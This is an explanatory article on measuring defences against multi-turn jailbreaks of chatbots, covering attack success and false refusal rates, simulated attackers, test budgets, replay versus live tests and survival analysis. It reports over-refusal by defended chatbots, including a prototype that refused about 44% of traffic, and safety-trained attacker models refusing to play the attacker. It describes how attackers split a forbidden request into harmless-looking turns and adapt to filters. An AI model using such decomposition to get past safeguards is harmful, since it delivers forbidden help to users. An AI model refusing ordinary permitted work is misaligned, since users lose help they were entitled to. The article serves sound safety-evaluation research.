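# Measuring how well defences against multi-turn jailbreaks work

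## What a multi-turn jailbreak defence is and what a test of one measures

Developers train chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. They often add separate filters that can block a message or a reply. A jailbreak is a way of writing to the chatbot that gets the forbidden help anyway, sometimes with a single message. A multi-turn jailbreak gets it through a conversation of several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

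The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term "misuse safeguards" for developers' technical measures meant to stop users getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A multi-turn jailbreak defence is a misuse safeguard that has to work across a conversation. Researchers and security companies have proposed many such defences and usually report how many attacks each one stops, but these figures are hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

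### How a conversation can hide its purpose

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. A customer asks who the guests at the country house are, and the chatbot lists five. The customer asks which of them come back in the sequel, and the chatbot names four. The customer then asks about the fifth, and the chatbot reveals the murderer by replying that the doctor is serving a life sentence.

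No single message contains a request to name the murderer, so a filter that checks each message separately for one would not flag any of them. A message like "And the fifth?" is harmless in almost any conversation. A reader wondering whether to buy the sequel could also ask the same questions, so a filter that stopped everyone who asked them would turn away honest customers.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the cleanest case, in which a user splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q1, ..., qk* that are together enough to achieve *h*, though no single request is. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, describes a looser pattern. The early turns set up a harmless-looking frame, and the user makes the real request openly only late in the conversation, after the model has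 accepted part of the framing. A filter that checks one message at a time may catch this second kind of attack if the late request is explicit enough to recognise without the rest of the conversation.

### The kinds of defence

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences by when they act, from model training to a final check on the output. Its experiments use single-message attacks. For conversations, sorting defences by how much of the exchange they take into account is more useful.

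Refusal training is a defence built into the target model, the chatbot under attack in a test. It can draw on the whole conversation, because the model bases each reply on everything before it. Pramod and colleagues still call this layer brittle, and treat an external monitor as the second layer behind it.

A detector is a defence outside the target model. It scores messages or whole conversations and intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. Many detectors process one turn at a time. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), a study of a new detection method, tested seven existing classifiers and gave the earlier conversation to only two, because most do not accept it.

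Detectors that cover more than one turn can reread the full transcript at every turn, read only the last few turns, or carry a running state forward. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that carries a state, using a small network that updates its memory after each user message. On 210 recorded multi-turn jailbreaks, it caught 83%, and none of nine rival detectors caught more than 61%. These results probably make the detector look better than it is, because the researchers work for Highflame, the company that developed it, and some of the test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, though not the same samples.

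Reading more of a conversation does not always help a classifier detect attacks. In the same study, Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, did worse with the full transcript than with the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that the harmless opening dilutes the signal. The Conf-Guard experiments had a similar result with Llama Guard 3, an older and smaller model in that family. With the threshold set so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, it let through 47.6% of one set of simulated attacks when it read single turns and 73.1% when it read the history as well. On conversations built from human-written attacks, the two rates were nearly the same, at 68.5% and 69.7%.

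Filters on the reply can also miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, combined a filter on the user's input with one that scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, later showed in tests that attackers could get past a filter that read replies in isolation, because some replies, like the doctor's life sentence, look innocent without the message they answer. The new filter reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. That is about half the rate per query, although two weaknesses are too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

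### One test from start to finish

In a test, the experimenters give the attacker an objective, which is a forbidden result to obtain from the target model. The attacker may be a person or a simulated adversary, which is a language model instructed or trained to play the part, though a person may well do better. The experimenters also set a budget that limits the attacker's turns, retries and fresh starts. In the stricter of its two settings, MT-JailBench allowed ten exchanges with the target model in total, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts.

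Then the loop runs.

1. The attacker writes a message, *x1*. Some detectors score it straight away and can end the conversation here.
2. The target model writes a reply, *y1*. A detector that covers replies scores it before the user gets it, and withholds it if the score reaches the threshold.
3. If the reply goes through, the judge decides whether it achieves the objective. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.
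4. If it does not, the attacker goes on to *x2*, retries the same turn, goes back to an earlier point or gives up.

The run for that objective ends when the judge finds a success, the attacker gives up, or the budget runs out. It also ends if the detector stops the conversation, unless the budget allows a fresh start. The record of a conversation with *T* turns is the sequence (*x1, y1, ..., xT, yT*). The experimenters repeat the procedure for every objective on their list.

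Real studies don't always follow this scheme. For one Conf-Guard dataset, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the target and the judge that labelled the target's replies as jailbroken or not. Three people checked a tenth of the attack conversations in three of the six datasets and agreed with the machine labels 95.5% of the time on average. The researchers ran the detectors only after generating the conversations, so the attacker could not try another approach when a detector caught it.

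### Attack success rate and false refusal rate

Two proportions come out of such a test. The attack success rate (ASR) describes the attacks:

ASR = objectives the attacker achieves ÷ objectives the attacker tries

The false refusal rate (FRR) needs a separate set of conversations in which nobody is attacking:

FRR = harmless conversations the defence stops ÷ harmless conversations in the test

Some studies calculate the ASR over attack conversations instead of objectives, which can give a very different result. If a test runs five attack conversations for each of ten objectives, and one conversation succeeds for each objective, the ASR is 20% per conversation but 100% per objective. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the ASR is commonly a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. When a detector is in place, a harmful reply counts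 only if it reaches the user.

Neither rate means much alone. The figures in this table are invented.

| Defence | Objectives achieved, out of 100 | ASR | Harmless conversations stopped, out of 1,000 | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Stops every conversation at the start | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Stops half of all conversations at random | 30 | 30% | 500 | 50% |
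| A useful detector | 12 | 12% | 10 | 1% |

The defence that stops everything has an ASR of zero and is worthless. The random stopping row is more instructive, because a vendor could truthfully advertise that defence as halving successful attacks. The Conf-Guard paper makes the same point about its own method, which has a mathematical guarantee on the share of attacks it blocks. Halting every conversation before the first reply would trivially satisfy that guarantee.

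Something close to this has happened in practice. Sharma and colleagues had human attackers test a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and no report contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot service. A later version, built for a narrower set of chemical-weapons questions, raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues put the rate for their system at 0.05%. These figures are shares of all traffic, which includes some real attacks, so they only approximate an FRR.

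Test results also depend on which harmless conversations are used. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) compares real user traffic with tidy synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel, and finds that the synthetic chats make a detector look better than it is.

### Three questions inside one attack success rate

Suppose a company reports an attack success rate of 5% for its defended chatbot. The rate could be low because the target model refused nearly everything by itself, because the detector blocked the attacks, or because the attacker was weak.

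*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. A trial uses a sample of patients to estimate survival in a wider population, and it would be invalid to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. What an ASR estimates depends on the definition of success, the range of objectives and the conditions under which the attacker works. If two ASRs differ in these respects, comparing them may not be meaningful, even with large samples.

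In principle, the robustness of the target model is the easiest part to isolate, by leaving out the detector and keeping the attacker, budget and judges the same. In MT-JailBench, one attack method tested this way achieved 67.3% of its objectives against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18.3% against the newer GPT-5. Even this doesn't strictly compare the models alone, because a company may run its own safety filters behind the service that outsiders test. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their ASRs as system-level measurements.

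Attack success against the same target varies with the strength of the attacker. Against GPT-4o, with the same strict budget and the same judges, the five attack methods in that benchmark had success rates from 17.6% to 67.3%. A defence tested only against the weakest method would seem to work well even if it did nothing, because most of that method's attacks already fail. A bigger budget also strengthens many attackers by giving them more turns and more chances to retry.

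To measure how much of the protection comes from a detector, a test needs the attack success rate (ASR) with and without it. Luo and Han divide the fall in ASR by the ASR without the detector, and give the attacker the same number of queries in both runs. Sharma and colleagues published figures that allow the same calculation. On a sample of prompts from their human attackers, the ASR was about 16% for a model with no safety training, about 14% for the safety-trained model, 2% for the trained model with an input filter, and 0.5% for the trained model with filters on both input and output. The filters provided most of the protection, removing about 96% of the successes that remained after safety training (calculated from the published rates).

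The low starting point reflects the attacks more than the model. Sharma and colleagues think it was low because many attackers had altered the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. They also ran a test with automatically generated attacks, keeping only those that had worked on a model without safety training. In this test, the safety-trained model had an ASR of 86%, and the filters brought it below 5%, a fall of at least 94% by the same calculation. The filters therefore seem to have cut the ASR by almost the same proportion in both tests, although the final ASRs differ perhaps tenfold. The tests used different filters and grading rules, so the close match may be luck.

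Another way to isolate the detector is to use a target model that hardly resists. Conf-Guard did this for half of its datasets by instructing the target to comply on the last turn, so that blocked attacks would mostly reflect the detector rather than the model's own refusals. The results suggest that a detector's contribution can vary with the target, enough to change which detector looks better. With thresholds again set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the classifier WildGuard let through 13.0% of attacks on the compliant Gemini target, and the HarmBench classifier let through 19.7%. When the same model had its normal refusals in place, the order reversed, with WildGuard letting through 23.6% and HarmBench 9.6%. Each figure is based on 208 attack conversations.

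## How adversaries are simulated and how the simulation distorts the result

An attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the attacker, so anyone judging a defence needs to know how the testers built the attacker. A simulated adversary is usually a language model plus software that controls when it retries, starts again or stops. Two teams can give their attackers the same objectives and still run very different tests, for example if one attacker gets five times as many tries or often refuses to attack.

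### The parts of a simulated adversary

For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published multi-turn attack methods from five kinds of component. They used the same attacker model, Qwen-2.5-32B from 2024, to write the messages for all five methods.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The objective | A general plan, such as a setting or an order of topics |
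| Prompt generation | The plan, the objective, the conversation so far and any earlier scores | The next message |
| Evaluation function | The target model's reply, or the whole conversation, and the objective | A yes-or-no verdict or a score |
| Prompt refinement | A message that failed, and the score it got | A reworded version of that message |
| Flow control | The conversation so far and the latest score | A decision to go on, retry the turn, go back or stop |

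In the bookshop example, the strategy might be to find out who the murderer is by asking about the sequel, and prompt generation turns that into a question about which characters return. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the evaluation function gives the reply a low score, flow control triggers a retry, and prompt refinement rewords the question. If the chatbot answers, flow control moves on to the next turn.

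The five methods differ in most of these components. Some use one fixed strategy for every objective, while others have a language model devise several. Some generate all the messages before the conversation starts, while others generate each message in response to the target's last reply.

The score from the evaluation function, or judge, can steer the attacker as well as determine whether the attack succeeded. An attacker that retries until the judge records a success also creates more chances for the judge to record one by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting the best of many replies can amplify false positives in this way.

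### How much the budget matters

Zhang and colleagues ran the five methods on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. They first gave each method the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model per objective. They then limited all five to 10 exchanges, which capped retries and ruled out fresh starts. No conversation could exceed five turns in either setting, so the larger limit allowed more retries and fresh starts but not longer conversations.

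The results against GPT-5 were as follows.

| Attack method, by general type | ASR, original budget | ASR, common limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance, backs up when off course | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance, retries after a refusal | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Several strategies, messages written during the conversation | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Several strategies, messages planned in advance | 35.2% | 15.1% |
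| Fixed strategy, messages written during the conversation | 24.1% | 24.8% |

The methods whose scores fell most under the common limit had relied on searching widely. The one that fell from 56.6% to 31.8% could try up to ten strategies under its original settings, but only one under the limit. The one that stayed near 24% had never depended on fresh starts, and the limit removed only some of its retries.

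Against GPT-4o, that last method scored 79.3% with the smaller budget and 74.2% with the larger one. Fewer tries are unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference is probably variation between runs. If so, a change of about five points in this experiment may mean little.

The table also doesn't reliably show which method is strongest, because each ASR comes from the method's own judge. When three judges had to agree, the 45.9% fell to 11.3%.

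More attempts raise the ASR even if the attacker does not improve. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, 90 independent attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same objective are less independent. One method achieved 31.8% within 10 exchanges. Five independent 10-exchange tries would reach 85% (calculated from the published rate), but the method reached only 56.6% with 50 exchanges. This is probably because objectives differ in difficulty, so the easy ones are achieved on the first try and the extra tries go to the hard ones. No simple formula will therefore convert a result at one budget into a result at another.

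Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the budget could reverse a ranking. They tested single-message attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. A method that repeatedly rewords its request was 32 points ahead of one that uses a fixed template, but the rewording method could get up to 25 replies per request while the template method got one. When both could get at most five, the rewording method was 50 points behind. They had also cut its parallel searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend matching budgets and reporting them.

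A useless defence could look good if it were tested with fewer exchanges than the undefended model. Suppose a vendor used the attack at the top of the table to test GPT-5, allowing 50 exchanges without a detector and 10 with one. The vendor could report that the ASR had fallen by 43%, even if the detector did nothing (calculated from the published rates).

### Reading the replies

To find out which component contributes most, Zhang and colleagues took the method that uses a fixed strategy and writes its messages during the conversation, and replaced its components one at a time with those of the other methods. The target was GPT-4o, and the budget was 20 exchanges in at most five turns, with up to three retries per turn.

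Replacing a method's prompt generation with another method's version lowered the attack success rate substantially, while changes to prompt refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two methods that write each message during the conversation did best against GPT-4o under the common limit with all three judges, at 67.3% and 59.8%, while none of the methods that plan their messages in advance got above 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing during the conversation makes better use of the target's replies.

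That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because the message generators also differ in other ways. The researchers had to simplify several components to make them interchangeable, and a component may work less well outside the attack it was designed for. They also used only one starting method and one target. Still, if reacting to replies is what makes an attacker strong, a test in which the attacker cannot react to the defence leaves out an important source of that strength.

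### Replay tests

A replay test has this limitation, because it uses conversations that already exist.

1. The researchers collect attack conversations and harmless conversations, and label them.
2. They feed each one to the detector turn by turn, as if it were happening now.
3. They note whether the score reaches the threshold, and at which turn.
4. They count the attacks that the detector stopped and the harmless conversations that it stopped by mistake.

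The Conf-Guard experiments were replay tests in this sense.

The advantage of replay is that every detector gets identical inputs. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, replayed a dataset that contains only the users' messages. They ran their detector on the latest message alone and then on all the user's messages so far. With the history, it missed 4.2% of attack conversations instead of 6.3%, and stopped 22.0% of harmless ones instead of 51.2%. Both versions ran on the same conversations, so the history must account for the difference on this dataset.

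Replay also lets another laboratory run a new detector on the same files years later without paying for an attacker or a target model.

How useful recorded conversations are for testing a defence depends on which attacks they contain. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) combines several sources because no single collection covers all the known multi-turn strategies. Its test set has 5,856 jailbreaks in seven categories and 8,182 safe conversations, all between 2 and 102 turns long. The main dataset in *SafeDream* (2026), a study of early detection, has 30,695 jailbreaks, but they all come from one automated attack framework and average about five turns. A detector could do well on this dataset by recognising patterns specific to that framework.

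Recordings also go out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares ways of provoking unwanted behaviour in general. On one task, a set of fixed test conversations provoked hardly any failures in newer models within a year of its release. Methods that interacted with the model under test had the highest average success rates, at 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks, but they needed many queries. A detector tested on old recordings may therefore get credit for stopping attacks that would no longer work anyway.

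The most serious problem is that a recording can't show what an adversary would do after a block. Suppose a detector stops the bookshop conversation at "And the fifth?" A replay test ends there and counts the case as a success for the defence. A real customer could rephrase the question or open a new chat, but the recording has no message for either because nothing blocked the customer in the original conversation. If the researchers continued with the next recorded message, it would follow a reply that the original customer never received.

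Suppose a detector stops 80% of attacks in a replay test, and the attacker may open five separate conversations. If each has an independent 20% chance of getting past the detector, at least one will get past it 67% of the time. An attacker that learns from each block could do better, and one that repeats the same mistake would do worse.

Replay results are even harder to interpret when a defence changes the target's replies instead of ending the conversation. The recorded messages respond to what the undefended model wrote, so they may make no sense after the new replies. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes a related weakness in ordinary chatbot tests, where pre-written user messages lead to unnatural and shallow conversations.

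### Live tests

In a live test, the attacker interacts directly with the defended system, turn by turn, until it succeeds or its budget runs out. After each message, it receives either the target's reply or a sign that the defence has stepped in, and it can use this to decide what to do next. The researchers repeat the procedure for each defence, and once with no defence.

Live tests need more model calls than replay tests because they generate new conversations for every defence, while replay tests reuse one set. With 159 objectives and up to 50 exchanges for each, testing one attack method on one target can require 7,950 replies from the target, or 1,590 if the limit is 10 exchanges (calculated from MT-JailBench's settings). The attacker and the judge need additional model calls.

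Live tests are also noisier. A language model's output varies from run to run, so two defences never face quite the same attack, and researchers need more conversations to detect a difference of a given size.

Simulating attackers who adapt to a known defence is often worth the resources it takes, because such attackers have beaten many published defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test in which the attack search started from an undefended model and continued against each defence. The attack success rate (ASR) without a defence was 74%, with a margin of error from 69% to 79%. Of six safeguards that did not use a separate guard model, five left the ASR within that range. The guard model cut the ASR to 3%, which shows that adaptive attackers do not defeat every defence.

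A simulated adversary can also change in ways its designers did not intend. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines experiments in which language models play members of the public. Two simulated users who start with the same description can become different people when they are exposed to different conditions. The researchers check for this drift using facts that the experiment should not alter, such as the user's race.

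In a jailbreak test, the attacker is supposed to adapt its tactics to the defence but keep the same objective. If it abandons that objective after a polite refusal but not after a blunt one, the polite defence will get a lower ASR without being any better at recognising attacks. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the attacker is still pursuing the original objective at the end of each run.

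### A study that used both kinds of test

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, tested the same defences against both replayed and adaptive attacks. The attacker is a scammer, and the defence is a language model that reads the scammer's messages and chooses to reject, ask a question or comply. This is not quite a jailbreak, because the scammer is not trying to obtain forbidden text, but the test has a similar structure.

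The study compared three versions of the defence. The text-only version received just the conversation. The static version also received a summary of links between senders, organisations and contact details, along with a risk score. The temporal version received a summary that the system updated each round, including whether the risk was rising.

In the replay test, the scammer's messages followed a fixed script. In the adaptive test, the first message came from the same script, but the attacker rewrote each later one in response to the defence's last decision. A defence scored 1 for rejecting a scam in the first of four rounds, 0.75 in the second, 0.5 in the third, 0.25 in the fourth and 0 if it never rejected the scam.

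| Defence | Average score, replay | Average score, adaptive | Scams rejected in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.847 | 0.838 | 77.5% |
| Static | 0.950 | 0.944 | 92.5% |
| Temporal | 0.978 | 0.963 | 95.0% |

The temporal version scored slightly higher than the static one in both tests, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the two versions were interchangeable, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 26% of the time for replay (p = 0.26) and 63% of the time for the adaptive attacker (p = 0.63). This does not show that they are equally good, since a test on 80 matched pairs of cases can easily miss a small difference. The larger gap between the temporal and text-only versions was significant by the same method, with p-values of 0.0004 and 0.003.

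The scores barely changed between replay and adaptive attack, but the study's design makes this weak evidence that replay is good enough. Both tests used the same opening message, and a conversation ended as soon as the defence rejected it. The adaptive attacker could therefore adapt in at most 18 of the 80 cases against the text-only version, 6 against the static version and 4 against the temporal one (calculated from the first-round rejections). It also could not come back from another account after a rejection, as a real scammer can.

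Jiang and colleagues point out that their attacker responds only to the defence's decision to reject, ask or comply. If two defences make the same decision, the attacker sends both the same next message, even if they gave different reasons. The conversations can then stay identical for several rounds and hide a difference between the defences. An attacker that read the full response might reveal that difference.

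The versions with high scores also rejected most harmless conversations. In replays, the static version rejected 89% and the temporal version 84%, compared with 36% for text-only. When a defence rejects almost everyone at the first message, an adaptive attacker that isn't allowed to start again has little chance to adapt.

### How a weak attacker flatters a defence

A live test is only as demanding as its attacker. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that scores in interactive tests depend on the simulated user as well as the system under test. It cites studies in which small changes to the simulated user, such as making it more impatient, greatly changed success rates.

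One common weakness is that the attacker model refuses to write jailbreaks because of its own safety training. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks in preliminary experiments. With such an attacker and one attempt per objective, even a target that complied with every attack would have an attack success rate of only about 15%.

How often a model refuses to play the attacker varies a lot between models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) measured these refusals over thousands of sampled attacks in a system that trains one model to play both attacker and defender. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time as the attacker, and a variant modified to refuse less still refused 7.21% of the time. The researchers saw no such refusals from Qwen models.

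Other attackers start well and then lose their objective. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a frequent problem when language models play users over long conversations, and Owiredu-Ashley saw a trained attacker begin to copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. A 30-turn test may then contain only 15 turns of attack, so the defence appears to withstand a longer attack than it faced.

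Language models may also be too agreeable to simulate attackers well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 ordinary tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and wrote in a uniform style, which raised the tested systems' success rates above those with real people. The study simulated customers rather than attackers, but a model with the same tendencies could easily accept a refusal that a determined person would argue with.

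Training an attacker to succeed more often can make it repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other three times and rewarded the attacker only for success. The attacker wrote eight single-message attacks for each of 26 test objectives. Tava converted the attacks into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the average distance between attacks on the same objective.

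By the end of training, that distance was 61% to 63% of its original value. Over the same period, the share of objectives achieved at the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the loss of variety may reflect longer messages, which tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the distance was 68% to 72% of its original value. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the estimates may look more certain than they are.

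If a simulated attacker relies mostly on one type of attack, a detector that catches only that type can score very well. One broad type of framing accounted for 79% of the successful attacks at the end of one of Tava's training runs, but only 32% at the end of another that used the same training method. A detector that recognised that framing perfectly and nothing else would have removed those same percentages of successes (calculated from the published shares).

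Giving a simulated attacker more strategies may not make its conversations much more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the messages in MT-JailBench were between repeated runs against GPT-4o, with higher scores meaning more alike. The opening messages scored 0.77 for a method with several strategies and 0.81 for one with a fixed strategy. Averaged over all turns, the scores were 0.81 and 0.82. The researchers suggest that conversations may converge because they all have the same objective.

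### Counting only delivered attacks

Refusals by the attacker are the easiest of these weaknesses to correct. If the attacker never sends a message, the defence has done nothing, and the case should not count in its favour. The corrected rate is

ASR per delivered attack = successful attacks ÷ attacks that the attacker actually carried out

An attack that the detector blocks still belongs in the denominator, because the attacker carried it out and the detector is meant to stop such attacks.

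Suppose two companies each plan 100 attack conversations against their own chatbot. Company A's attacker never refuses, while company B's attacker refuses to start 40 of its 100.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks planned | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks delivered | 100 | 60 |
| Successful attacks | 18 | 15 |
| ASR over planned attacks | 18% | 15% |
| ASR over delivered attacks | 18% | 25% |

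Company B's chatbot seems safer when the 40 missing attacks are included in the calculation. Excluding them raises its attack success rate (ASR) from 15% to 25% and reverses the ranking.

The corrected figure describes only the attacks that took place. An attacker model probably refuses the most alarming objectives more often, and the chatbot may respond differently to those. Company B's ASR would have been 15% if all 40 missing attacks had failed and 55% if they had all succeeded. The published result should give the number of missing attacks and their objectives. Better still, the company could rerun those 40 with an attacker that doesn't refuse.

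When a test makes several attempts per objective, an objective should count as tried if the attacker delivered at least one attempt. The number of delivered attempts still matters, because one attempt is a weaker test than five.

In multi-turn tests, the attacker may refuse partway through a conversation. If it refuses on three of ten turns, the target has faced only seven turns of attack. Discarding the conversation would waste those seven turns, and counting it as a full ten would overstate the pressure on the target. Researchers can let the attacker retry without counting the refused turn towards its turn limit, or they can report how many attack turns it delivered and compare defences at the same number.

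Cases where the attacker loses track of its objective are harder to count. Tava treats a message as a valid attack if it has at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and does not open with a stock refusal. This works reasonably well for single messages, but a polite note thanking the chatbot for its insights would also pass. Checking whether each message is harmful would be no better, because the early messages of a multi-turn jailbreak are often harmless by design. Someone has to read the whole conversation to decide whether the attacker was still working towards its objective or had started chatting.

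## How attack success changes with the number of turns

An attack success rate (ASR) of 40% after ten turns can result from attacks that succeed early or late. A detector that needs four turns to recognise an attack would be nearly useless if most of the successful attacks worked on the first turn, but it could stop most of them if they needed eight turns or more. To tell these cases apart, researchers can record the turn at which each attack first succeeds and use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment.

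### Hazard, survival and cumulative success

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to conversations in which a user tries to talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. They looked for the first wrong answer, but the same definitions work for the first successful jailbreak. If *T* is the turn at which an attack first succeeds, the hazard at turn *t* is

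h(t) = probability that *T* = *t*, given no success before turn *t*

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the attack still hasn't succeeded after turn *t*. For that to happen, the attack must fail at every turn so far, so the survival function is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(t))

The cumulative success curve is 1 − S(t), the share of attacks that have succeeded by turn *t*. It equals the ASR at the last turn the budget allows.

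Suppose 100 customers try to get the bookshop chatbot to name the murderer.

| Turn | Customers still trying | Successes at this turn | Hazard | Survival | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 33% | 54% | 46% |

Of the 100 customers, 19 already know the answer by turn 3 and have stopped asking. The hazard at turn 3 is therefore 27 out of the remaining 81.

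The cumulative curve can level off but never fall, because an attack that succeeds at turn 2 still counts as a success at turn 3, even if the chatbot refuses everything from then on. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that long conversations weaken a model. The curve rises as long as attacks that haven't yet succeeded have some chance of succeeding at the next turn (the hazard), even if that chance shrinks every turn. Failed attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successes also push the curve up.

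### Turn caps and conversations that end early

In the bookshop example, testing the same chatbot with the same customers would give an ASR of 19% with a cap of two turns and 46% with a cap of three. A fair comparison of two defences needs the same cap for both, or at least a curve for each that the reader can compare at the same turn.

The success rate partway through a long test doesn't always match the success rate of a shorter test. An attacker told it has ten turns may spend the first five on harmless questions, so its success rate at turn five understates what it could have achieved with a five-turn limit.

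Statisticians call an attack that reaches the turn cap without succeeding "right-censored", because it might have succeeded if the conversation had continued. Li and colleagues, for example, stopped after eight follow-up messages and treated conversations with no wrong answer by then as censored.

Stopping a conversation at its first success saves money and doesn't change the curve. An attack that a detector blocks stays in the denominator as a failure. If a server crash ends a conversation early, researchers can treat the conversation as censored and drop it from the hazard calculation for later turns. This assumes that the conversation would have continued much like the others.

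That assumption fails when attackers give up because the attack is going badly. Suppose 40 of the 81 customers left after turn 2 had no real chance and quit, and the other 41 produced the 27 successes at turn 3. Treating the 40 as censored would raise the estimated hazard at turn 3 to 66% and the estimated cumulative success to 72%, although only 46 of the 100 customers learned the murderer's name.

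### When the easy objectives go first

Suppose a test has 100 objectives, 50 easy and 50 hard. At every turn, the attacker has a 30% chance of achieving each remaining easy objective and a 2% chance of achieving each remaining hard one. These chances never change. The table gives the expected results, with the number of objectives remaining at the start of each turn rounded to a whole number.

| Turn | Easy objectives left | Hard objectives left | Hazard | Cumulative success | Prediction from turn 1 |
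|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 49 | 13.7% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 12 | 46 | 7.8% | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 42 | 3.3% | 57.7% | 82.5% |

The hazard falls from 16% to 3.3%, although the model never becomes harder to attack, because the attacker achieves most of the easy objectives early and spends the later turns mainly on the hard ones. A falling hazard therefore does not necessarily mean that the model becomes more resistant during the conversation. The early successes in ADVERSA, the small study by Owiredu-Ashley, could have a similar cause.

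The last column shows the success rates predicted by applying the 16% from turn 1 to every objective at every turn. The prediction for turn 10 is 1 − 0.84^10, or 82.5%, which is almost 25 points too high.

The same effect can hide a decline in the model's resistance during a conversation. As the easy objectives drop out, the overall hazard can stay flat even if the chance of achieving each remaining objective rises.

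Real attacks vary in difficulty too, which is probably why extra tries in MT-JailBench helped less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for scripted attack conversations sent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini up to ten times each. For one older collection of scripts, the ASR rose from 6.2% with one trial per script to 21.8% with ten. If every script had been equally likely to succeed on each trial, the ASR with ten would have been 47% (calculated from the published one-trial rate).

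Selection of this kind may also explain a surprising result from Li and colleagues, who analysed 36,951 turns from nine models. A sudden change of subject between two messages sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, but conversations that had drifted further in total had a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to gradual drift. However, a conversation that survives a lot of drift probably concerns a question that the model knows well, so it would have been safer anyway. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with their finding that the quarter of conversations with the most total drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, much sooner than the low-risk ones.

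### Three explanations for the rise

An attacker might succeed more often with more turns simply because it gets more chances. A language model's replies vary, so a request that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

The attacker may also learn from a refusal and ask differently, either in the same chat or in a new one.

Alternatively, the growing context may itself make the model easier to jailbreak. After saying which four guests return in the sequel, the chatbot may treat the fifth guest's fate as one more harmless detail.

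The right defence depends on which explanation matters most. Limiting retries helps against an attacker that relies on making more attempts. Linking a user's separate chats to spot repeated attempts would help against an attacker that learns from earlier ones. A detector that reads the whole conversation is most valuable if the attack succeeds because of the earlier context.

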